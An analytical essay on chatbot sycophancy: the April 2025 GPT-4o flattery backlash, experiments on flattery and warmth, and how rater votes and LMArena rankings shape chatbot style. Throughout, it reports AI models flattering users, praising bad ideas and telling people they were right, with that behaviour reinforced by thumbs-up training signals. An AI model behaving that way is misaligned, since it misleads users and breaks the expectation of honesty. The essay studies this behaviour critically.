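The speed of the backlash is evidence against the idea that people gradually tired of compliments. OpenAI finished the release on Friday and was changing the model's instructions by Sunday night, whereas we would expect complaints caused by boredom to build up over months. The complaints also fit better with the explanation that users thought the praise was insincere, since they objected most to praise for terrible ideas, not to repeated pleasantries. But a screenshot of praise for a terrible idea is funnier than one of a repetitive greeting, so the posts that spread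 may not represent what bothered most users.

Earlier flattery could still have contributed to the backlash. Suppose ChatGPT complimented a user in 2 of every 10 answers before the update and in 9 of every 10 after it. Someone who read ten answers a day would get 27 compliments from Friday through Sunday, about as many as in the previous two weeks. That might be too much for a user already tiring of praise after months of it, but it would hardly bore a newcomer. If satiation contributed, the heaviest users should have complained most and new users very little. OpenAI presumably has the records to check this, but its posts don't compare these groups.

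Users in tests preferred the new version on average, but many other users could still dislike it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If 60 percent of them preferred the new version, it would easily win an A/B test, yet 200 million people would prefer the old one. Even if only one in a thousand of those people complained online, there would be 200,000 complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, which is compatible with most other users being content.

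The same person could also have given both verdicts. She might enjoy a compliment and click thumbs-up, then grow suspicious a few days later after noticing that every idea gets one. Both reactions would be sincere, because the rating would concern a single answer and the complaint would concern the pattern across many. OpenAI's admission about short-term feedback suggests that the company favors this explanation. Following the same users from the A/B test through the public release would show whether their opinions changed or whether different people were complaining.

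Whichever explanation is right, the complaints worked. OpenAI's staff could read what people were posting and overrule the metrics, so the complaints could succeed without changing the average rating. OpenAI says only that it monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so the ratings may have started to fall too. The company promised to consider testers' concerns when approving future releases, even if an A/B test looks good.

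### What a compliment is worth

Praise from an adviser is useful only if the adviser praises good ideas more often than bad ones. Suppose that a user thinks her business idea has a 50 percent chance of being good. She asks a chatbot that praises 95 percent of good ideas and 90 percent of bad ones, and it praises hers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

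P(good | praise) = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The compliment has raised her estimate from 50 to about 51 percent, so it has told her almost nothing. A more selective chatbot, which praises 60 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones, would be far more informative:

| Chatbot | Praises good ideas | Praises bad ideas | Chance that a praised idea is good | Chance that an unpraised idea is good |
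|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Selective | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The indiscriminate chatbot gives useful information only when it withholds praise, which it does for 7.5 percent of ideas. It would also mislead a user who mistook it for the selective chatbot, because she would become 86 percent confident in her idea when she should be 51 percent confident.

A user can discover the problem quickly by submitting an idea she knows is bad, such as the one about soggy cereal. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found that Reddit users ran similar checks, testing whether ChatGPT's answers were consistent and comparing them with answers from other chatbots.

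Unlike boredom, this loss of value doesn't require much repetition, because one compliment for an obviously terrible idea can make a user doubt all the others. A break from the chatbot probably wouldn't reverse it either.

Milder flattery is harder to detect. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, argued during the revolt that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and he expected later models to flatter more skillfully. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) supports part of this argument with simulations of users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they talk to a chatbot that may tell them what they want to hear. Users who know that it may do this become convinced of falsehoods much less often than naive users, and they quickly grow skeptical if the chatbot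 is too sycophantic. But sycophancy still misleads these informed users more than random errors do.

Real users may value a compliment for reasons other than the information it gives them. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirming answers for emotional support. They might still find these answers comforting after learning that the chatbot affirms everyone.

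### Flattery that people see through

Earlier research suggests that flattery often keeps its appeal even when people recognize it as insincere. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes a laboratory experiment in which 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received flattery they knew had nothing to do with their performance, and the rest received generic feedback. The people who were flattered still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who received generic feedback. Their responses were similar to those of the people who believed their praise was sincere.

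But the experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise. It also involved a single session, when a computer that gave compliments was still a novelty. ChatGPT's users in 2025 had received the same kind of praise for months and often relied on its advice.

Familiarity doesn't necessarily protect people from a computer's flattery. In *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, Johnson and Gardner (2005) summarize an earlier study they ran with a colleague, in which experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery much as people respond to flattery from other people, while inexperienced users did not. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite, because they thought experienced users would be more aware that a computer is just a machine. But the experienced users also tended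 to believe that the computer was telling the truth, so the study doesn't show that flattery works on people who don't believe it. Using computers in the early 2000s was also very different from reading chatbot prose for years.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested obvious flattery by humans in experiments published in 2010. They gave people a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense. The readers overwhelmingly recognized it as flattery with an ulterior motive, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. But those who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store more favorably than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that a compliment automatically creates a good feeling, which remains even after people think about the motive and correct for it.

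In another experiment, people chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately after reading the flattering leaflet, 54 percent picked the flattering store, compared with 80 percent of those who chose three days later, according to a summary by the researchers' university (HKUST, 2010). The good feeling seems to have outlasted the correction. Flattery had no such influence on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, which suggests that flattery works by satisfying a wish to feel good about oneself.

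Someone who sees through ChatGPT's praise probably gets more of it the next day, which reminds him why he distrusts it, whereas the store's customers had three days to forget. These reminders could keep the correction active and prevent the delayed gain. A quick click on the thumbs-up button is closer to the five-second condition, in which people had little time to think about why someone was praising them. This would help explain how the same praise could earn good ratings and provoke angry posts, though OpenAI's posts contain no evidence of how long people thought before clicking.

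Another possible reason for the difference is that many people saw the worst examples in screenshots of ChatGPT praising someone else. Chan and Sengupta propose in *Observing flattery* that people who observe an apparently sincere compliment compare themselves with its recipient and have a spontaneous negative reaction. The theory doesn't fit this case well, since few people would envy the inventor of the soggy cereal cafe. But observers also don't get the pleasure of being praised, so flattery probably seems less attractive in posts shared online than it does to its recipient.

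*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning weakens the effect of a chatbot's flattery. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The other two groups also read that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of these was told that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

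The banner that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. They didn't make people feel any less understood, validated or cared for. They also didn't reliably reduce people's belief that they had been right in the conflict or increase their willingness to repair it.

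These results support the idea that recognizing flattery changes what people think of the flatterer more than how the flattery makes them feel. But a banner is a weak substitute for catching a chatbot praising a terrible idea, because people can read the warning and assume that it applies to others. A banner may still have a small benefit, since the estimated effects on people's belief that they were right went in the hoped-for direction, and the uncertainty around them includes effects that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the researchers relied on earlier work for the effects of sycophancy itself, including *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people trusted such a chatbot more than a less agreeable one.

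Believing that flattery is insincere therefore seems to reduce its appeal only partly. Someone can decide that a compliment is worthless and still enjoy it. Users may need a further reason to protest openly, such as praise so undeserved that they feel mocked, or a fear that the flattery will hurt someone.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and some people found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, demanding the old model's return. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that Altman announced on August 12 that GPT-4o was coming back. The model became a default option for paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before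 any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. People also resented losing the choice. Others disliked GPT-5's manner, and one person didn't care whether it was more intelligent because "a lot of smart people are assholes". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users, just as the complaints in April didn't show how many people disliked flattery.

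Many of the protesters wanted GPT-4o back for its warmth, but some missed its creativity or had built their work around it, so they were not necessarily asking for flattery. The version they lost was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, though it descended from a version that Altman had called too sycophantic. The users who missed its warmth had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner over months of use, while others had found a stronger form of that manner unbearable within a weekend.

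## Trials that followed users of warm and agreeable chatbots for weeks

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o's return had chosen to use it for months, so their attachment doesn't show how an ordinary person would react to the same warmth. Two large trials avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different manners and asking them the same questions repeatedly for weeks. The chatbots in a British trial ranged from cold to warm, while those in an American trial agreed with participants, stayed neutral or challenged them. These trials are the most direct tests of whether people like a chatbot's tone more or less with repeated exposure, though neither examined vocabulary or punctuation.

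### Mitsuku and other companions

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, communication researchers at Tilburg University, published a smaller study in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had 118 people, mostly students, hold seven conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for social chatbots four times. The participants enjoyed meeting Mitsuku but never felt much friendship with it, and their ratings of its empathy, the quality of the interaction and their own sense of intimacy fell over the three weeks.

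In van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019), the two researchers explain that Mitsuku began to repeat itself, barely remembered earlier conversations and sometimes gave incomprehensible answers. Participants may have tired of its manner, or they may have needed several conversations to find out how limited it was. The study also had no control group, as Guingrich and Graziano point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). In their own controlled trial, they assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no overall difference in social health between the two groups. Because the trial compared a chatbot with word games, it can't show which kind of chatbot people prefer.

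Other research suggests that some people grow fonder of a chatbot over time. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks and found that their bonds with the chatbot formed gradually. But Replika is a companion app, and anyone who found it tiresome would have had little reason to keep using it.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, followed 110 people with AI companions as they talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of the new chatbot moved closer to their view of their own companion. Feelings about one chatbot may therefore carry over to another, so results from enthusiasts may not apply to people who have never wanted a companion.

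### First impressions of an agreeable chatbot

Research on sycophancy has mostly examined single encounters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a conflict in which most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either sided with them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13 percent more inclined to use the agreeable chatbot again.

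One of the experiments also varied the tone, so that some replies sounded warm and human and others neutral and mechanical. Tone had no detectable effect on ratings of quality or on people's intention to return, but people responded more favorably when the chatbot took their side.

AI wrote all the replies in another experiment, but Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written them. The human label raised the intention to return by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, which is further evidence of source stigma. Telling participants they were right raised it by 0.96 points, so agreement could slightly more than offset the effect of the AI label.

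Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable chatbot with one that told participants they had behaved badly, so some of its advantage may come from people's dislike of criticism. They considered using neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as tacit approval. The experiment also involved only one encounter, so it can't show whether people would still enjoy the agreement after twenty conversations.

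### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the British trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the other half debated government policy.

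Everyone used the same underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but at different levels of warmth. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it chooses its next word. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired warm and cold answers to train another list of numbers, v, that shifts the model toward warm answers when they add it and toward cold ones when they subtract it:

adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ · v

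The trial set the chatbot's warmth with a number, λ, which took the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Higher values made the chatbot warmer. If a user mentioned a bad week at work, the warmest version might reply that it felt sad for her and had once been through something similar, while the coldest would deal with the problem and show no personal interest. The researchers used this numerical adjustment instead of telling the model to be warm or cold because users can talk a model out of such instructions, and the adjustment was much harder to override.

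In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, while the answers stayed about equally coherent. Sycophancy on a standard test also rose, from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Because the warmer chatbots were also more agreeable, the trial can't separate the effects of the two traits.

### How the lead shrank

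After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on scales from "boring" to "engaging", "dislike" to "like" and "unhelpful" to "helpful". In the first session, people with a warm chatbot (set above zero) rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold one (set below zero) rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Ratings of warm chatbots fell by an average of 0.17 points per session, while ratings of cold ones rose by 0.19. There are 19 steps between the first session and the twentieth, so the two slopes together account for the whole change:

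11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4.2

People with warm chatbots lowered their ratings by about 3.2 points in total, and people with cold ones raised theirs by about 3.6. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between the groups therefore came from people who grew to like a cold chatbot more. Much of the change looks like an acquired preference for the plainer manner rather than satiation with the warm one, which the gap alone would not show.

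We can't tell whether people would eventually find the cold chatbots more engaging, because nobody collected ratings after the twentieth session. If both straight-line trends continued, the cold chatbots would overtake the warm ones about 4 / 0.36 ≈ 11 sessions after the end of the trial. But Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings, and the slopes would look much the same if most of the change had happened in the first week and then stopped. A lead that shrank by about 5 percent per session would also go from 11 points to 4 during the trial, but it would still be about 2 points 11 sessions later and would never reach zero.

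We also don't know why the cold chatbots became more appealing. Many participants would have been used to ChatGPT or something like it. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models and estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as theirs at a setting of 0.28. To someone used to that, a cold chatbot would have been less familiar than a warm one, so they had more room to grow to like it, while the appeal of warmth may already have been wearing off. Participants may also have changed what they compared the chatbot with. Each of them used only one version, so they probably judged it against other chatbots at first and against their earlier conversations with it later. That could bring the ratings of warm and cold chatbots closer together without much change in which one people would choose if offered both.

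The British studies ran from April to June 2025, so some participants may have read about ChatGPT's flattering update while they were rating a warm chatbot, which could have affected their ratings.

### Moderate warmth and steady helpfulness

Participants found the chatbots most appealing at a moderately warm setting of 0.5 and liked the warmest version less. Appeal therefore rose and then fell with warmth, much like the inverted U for repeated exposure. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. The drop could also be due to perceived insincerity, because the warmest chatbot displayed strong emotions and claimed experiences that users knew it had never had. Its answers stayed coherent, so garbled text is an unlikely cause.

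The typical 2025 model was slightly less warm than the setting participants liked best. If their tastes resemble the public's, a developer that relied only on how people felt after a conversation would have made its chatbots slightly warmer.

Warmth made no detectable difference to ratings of helpfulness, either on average or over the month. If engagingness had declined because users discovered that their warm chatbot gave poor advice, they would probably have rated it less helpful too. They seem to have enjoyed its manner less while finding it just as useful. That fits satiation better than a growing awareness of poor quality, which was hard to rule out for Mitsuku.

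The conversation topic had a similar effect to warmth. In the first session, people who discussed their emotions rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did, but the difference disappeared when ratings were averaged over the month. Their ratings of its helpfulness also fell relative to those of the policy group. Mitsuku's users had complained about its poor memory, but in the British trial, the chatbot's ability to remember earlier conversations made no difference to these ratings.

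### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the motivation to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after she has stopped enjoying most of them. Mere exposure research mainly measures liking, so we can't infer from a decline in liking whether people will use a chatbot less.

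Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots. People therefore grew more reluctant to part with the warm chatbots while finding them less engaging. After the month, people who had used warm chatbots were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

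Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Being asked whether they were sad that the conversations had finished meant something different earlier in the study, when they knew there would be more. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose a paid routine, since 93 percent said they had enjoyed the study. That could explain some of the increase that all the groups shared, but not why distress was higher with warm chatbots.

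The researchers also tested attachment by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to leave at once or take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of these participants, 44 percent stayed, compared with roughly 28 percent of a separate group who had talked to the chatbot on only one day. But participants with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to stay than those with cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of them may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity.

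For each participant, Kirk and colleagues then checked whether liking and wanting had gone up or down during the month:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Liking rose for 59 percent of participants across all five settings, so repeated use didn't generally put people off. The 23 percent who wanted their chatbot more while liking it less are the most worrying group, because they might keep using it without enjoying it. Warm chatbots increased this group by roughly 4 percentage points. The classification counts even a tiny rise or fall, so some of these people had probably hardly changed.

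Declining excitement alone is no cause for concern, since it also happens in happy marriages, but people usually come to understand each other better as it fades. Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011) had pairs of strangers talk for varying amounts of time, and those who talked more liked each other more, partly because each found the other responsive. In the British trial, people felt better understood by warm chatbots than by cold ones, but this feeling declined by about 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots. A month with a warm chatbot also brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

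### Three weeks of agreement

The American trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), tested agreement separately from tone. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that automatic agreement could do harm.

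All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, and the challenging one questioned them. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even when not told to, a second pass removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers before the user saw them. The neutral chatbot is therefore a fairer comparison than the disapproving one used in the single-encounter experiments.

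After each conversation, participants rated how well the chatbot had understood them, how helpful it had been and how they felt. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot gave higher ratings on all three than those who used the neutral one. Over the three weeks, ratings of feeling understood rose slightly with both chatbots, and more steeply with the sycophantic one. The other ratings, including mood and certainty about one's own view, stayed flat or fell slightly.

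By the end, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This inclination is closer to wanting than to liking. It appeared early and lasted, whereas separation distress in the British trial grew mainly at the end.

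They were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers planned this comparison as exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the three chatbots, labeled Model A, B and C, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

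This study measured a first impression, so it doesn't show what people would choose after weeks of agreement. In the British trial, the advantage of warm chatbots was largest at the first session, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. It is less clear whether the same is true of agreement, because the American participants still rated the sycophantic chatbot higher after twelve conversations. The researchers did not offer them the same three-way choice at the end, which would have answered the question.

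### Why feeling understood fell in one trial and rose in the other

The two trials appear to contradict each other about perceived understanding, though they differed in several ways:

| | British trial | American trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trait that varied | Warmth, from cold to very friendly | Agreement, with the same tone throughout |
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
| Topics | Personal wellbeing or UK policy | Personal dilemmas |
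| Schedule | 20 conversations in four weeks | 12 conversations in three weeks |
| Measure of understanding | Three statements, rated weekly | A rating after each conversation |
| Change over time | Fell | Rose |

Perceived understanding fell in the British trial with cold chatbots as well as warm ones, and rose in the American trial with the neutral chatbot as well as the agreeable one. Warmth and agreeableness may explain why the change was steeper in some groups, but they can't explain why the two trials moved in opposite directions. That difference must come from something that all the groups in each trial had in common, so the results don't show that people see through warmth but not through agreement.

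One possible explanation is the model. Llama 3.1 70B is much smaller than the leading systems of its time, and its users may have noticed the kind of repetition that disappointed Mitsuku users. Memory is a less likely explanation, because people felt increasingly understood by the American chatbots even though those retained nothing between conversations, and half of the British participants had a chatbot with memory.

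Topics probably contributed. A chatbot arguing for a fixed position on government policy has little chance to show that it understands someone, whereas every American participant brought a personal problem. But Kirk and colleagues report a decline across all conditions, and half of their participants were talking about their own lives.

The timing of the ratings could explain some of the difference in results. The American participants gave their first rating after one conversation and their last after twelve. The British participants first rated how understood they felt at the end of a week, after five conversations, and gave their last rating after twenty. If this feeling grows for about the first ten conversations and then fades, a straight line through the American ratings would slope upward and one through the British ratings would slope downward. Neither paper reports such a turning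 point, so this is only a possibility.

The wording of the questions may matter most. Two of the three statements in the British trial were that the AI "is aware of what I am thinking or feeling" and that it "really understands me", which are partly claims about whether the machine has a mind. The American participants rated how well understood they felt in the conversation they had just finished. Someone could feel well understood during a conversation and still decide days later that a computer program isn't aware of anything. The trials may therefore have measured different things, and both results could be correct.

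This would also affect how we interpret the British decline. If people increasingly doubted that anything in the chatbot understood them, their pleasure in its warmth might have faded partly because it seemed insincere, as well as through satiation. The faster decline with warmer chatbots is consistent with that. Neither trial included a break followed by more conversations, which could have helped separate the two explanations.

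### Fading appeal is not contempt

In the British results, warm chatbots lost about 3 points out of 100 over the month but still finished ahead of cold ones. This is closer to enjoying something a little less while still wanting it than to the disgust people express online when they call something slop. In the American trial, the sycophantic chatbot kept its advantage in helpfulness, users' mood and how understood they felt.

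The dropout figures also show little sign of a backlash. In the British trial, 91 percent of the people who started the conversations stayed to the end, and those with warm chatbots were no more likely to leave than those with cold ones. In the American trial, 84 percent of participants with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three chatbots. The researchers in both trials paid people to stay, so mild irritation would not have shown up in these figures. But if many people had come to despise a warm or sycophantic chatbot, we would expect more of them to have left despite the payment.

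These trials mostly lacked the conditions that provoked the backlash of April 2025. The chatbots' manner didn't change suddenly, so participants had no different earlier version to compare it with. They used the chatbots in private and probably saw no screenshots of them praising other people's terrible ideas. The American participants discussed plausible decisions from a prepared list, so they had little chance to discover that their chatbot would support almost anything.

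The exposure was also fairly light. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes over a month. Many office workers spend more time than that with a chatbot in a week, and researchers don't pay them to tolerate its style.

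## Whether the dislike reaches the ratings that train chatbots

Users who are tired of "Great question!" can complain online, change the settings or leave, but this affects the next chatbot only if raters start to choose differently or developers decide to act. Developers can also act against what raters prefer. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' thumbs-up clicks more weight in training, then withdrew the resulting model after many complaints.

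### How many raters have to dislike a marker

The formula that turns a gap between two reward scores into a rater's likely choice is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it also works in reverse. Suppose that two answers are equally good but only one contains a certain marker, and let p be the share of comparisons that this answer wins. The reward model should then learn

r(with marker) − r(without marker) = ln(p / (1 − p))

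which is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below.

Imagine 100 raters who each judge the same number of pairs. Thirty dislike the marker and choose the answer that contains it only 20 percent of the time. The other seventy mildly like it and choose that answer 60 percent of the time. Together they produce

p = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.48

and a difference in score of ln(0.48 / 0.52), or about −0.08. Training would therefore discourage the marker slightly. Most of the raters like it, but the minority feels more strongly. The balance tips when averse raters make up exactly 25 percent of the total.

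That leaves a narrow margin. If seven of the thirty raters who dislike the marker stop rating, only 23 of the remaining 93 dislike it. That is just under 25 percent, so the learned reward turns positive.

| Averse raters who still rate | Their share of all raters | Comparisons the marker wins | Learned difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 15 | 18% | 53% | +0.12 |
| 0 | 0% | 60% | +0.41 |

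People who strongly dislike a chatbot's style are probably the most likely to stop using it, so their opinions are missing from the ratings. Those who stay but never rate responses are missing too. The public backlash could therefore grow while the ratings become more favorable to AI style. A developer that pays a fixed group of raters avoids most of this problem.

Raters who stay can vote against a marker only when one answer has it and the other doesn't, and such pairs become rarer as a chatbot goes from using the marker in half of its answers to using it in nearly all of them. At 50 percent use, about half of all pairs differ in this way. At 90 percent, only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent do, and at 99 percent, about 2 percent do.

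### Words that raters favor, and words they have heard about

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) set out to imitate the work of raters. They first looked for words that become more common in the later stages of training. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other had gone through those stages, including training on human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the other's, while "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

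Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one version with many such words and the other with few. Because companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used, most of them in Africa. They excluded almost half for careless or implausibly fast answers. The rest picked the version with more of the words in 52.4 percent of 4,039 choices, a score difference of about 0.10 by the Bradley-Terry formula.

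The evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper reports. The main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made about 19 of them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between abstracts, also gives 52.4 percent, but its standard error is about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The paper calls this estimate highly significant because it tests the figure against zero instead of 50 percent.

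Juzek and Ward knew that people had turned against "delve", so they also discarded any abstract that contained one of 21 notorious words, including "realm" and "groundbreaking". The experiment therefore measured the taste for words that few people complain about. One of these, "nuanced", may still have put people off. In pairs where the wordier version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the two groups of pairs may have differed in other ways.

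In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without words it overuses, including "delve". When the version with those words used "delve" in its first sentence, people chose the other version about 58 percent of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52 percent of the time, which is too close to even to show a clear preference. The study was small, and forcing ChatGPT to include particular words probably made some abstracts worse. But that problem affected both kinds of pairs, so it doesn't easily explain the different reaction to "delve".

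Together, the two experiments suggest that raters mark down a word once they associate it with AI and slightly favor similar words that they don't. Dislike can therefore reach the ratings, at least for well-known markers. How much it does depends on who the raters are. Most criticism of "delve" has come from the Global North, but many paid raters live elsewhere, and some may never have heard that the word is seen as a sign of AI.

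### Two summers of votes on LMArena

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site reveals the names after the vote and uses the votes to rank the models. Caoui (2025) reports in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that the site had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, and that its users include many researchers, engineers and early adopters. Most of them have presumably read a lot of chatbot prose. If exposure makes people vote against AI style, the effect should appear in these votes sooner than among the general public.

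In August 2024, the site's researchers introduced a correction for style because some models ranked higher than their abilities seemed to justify. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, it adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β(A) − β(B) + γ · z)))

Here, β is each model's strength, z is how much more of a stylistic feature A's answer has than B's, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, so twenty extra words count for far more when the answers have 20 and 40 words than when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates every β and γ together, so a model gets less credit for votes that can be explained by the length or layout of its answers.

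After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Length had a larger effect than headers, lists or bold type. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can take away too much, because a longer answer may win by being more complete.

The operators later extended the correction to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each conversation. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They even lost to very negative answers, probably because some users had asked the chatbots to insult them.

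These win rates don't show the effect of enthusiasm alone, since cheerful models may also be better or more thorough. Caoui's analysis of LMArena votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025 controls for length, formatting and the quality of each model. The coefficient for a positive tone is only 0.054, so a positive answer would win about 51 percent of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. The two estimates use different categories of tone, but much of the enthusiastic answers' 64 percent win rate probably comes from their other qualities.

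The averages also hide large disagreements between users. For emoji, Caoui estimates a mean preference of 0.093 with a standard deviation of 1.176 across users. If tastes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 47 percent of users dislike emoji even though the average preference is slightly positive. A user one standard deviation below the mean would choose the answer with emoji about 25 percent of the time, and a user one standard deviation above it about 78 percent. As in the invented example, some users strongly dislike the feature, but others like it just enough to outweigh them. The estimate of the spread is uncertain because the average user contributed only about two votes in the 2024 data and even fewer in the 2025 data.

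Meanwhile, the answers on the site acquired more of the features that people complain about:

| Average answer on LMArena | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains emoji | 2% | 15% |
| Positive tone | 12% | 18% |
| Passages in bold | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 563 | 995 |

Different models and requests account for some of this change. Still, more than a year after "delve" became notorious, chatbots were on the whole writing longer and more decorated answers. Users who dislike a style that both answers share can vote that both are bad. The proportion of English comparisons that ended this way fell from 18.8 to 11.4 percent, though better answers could explain the decline.

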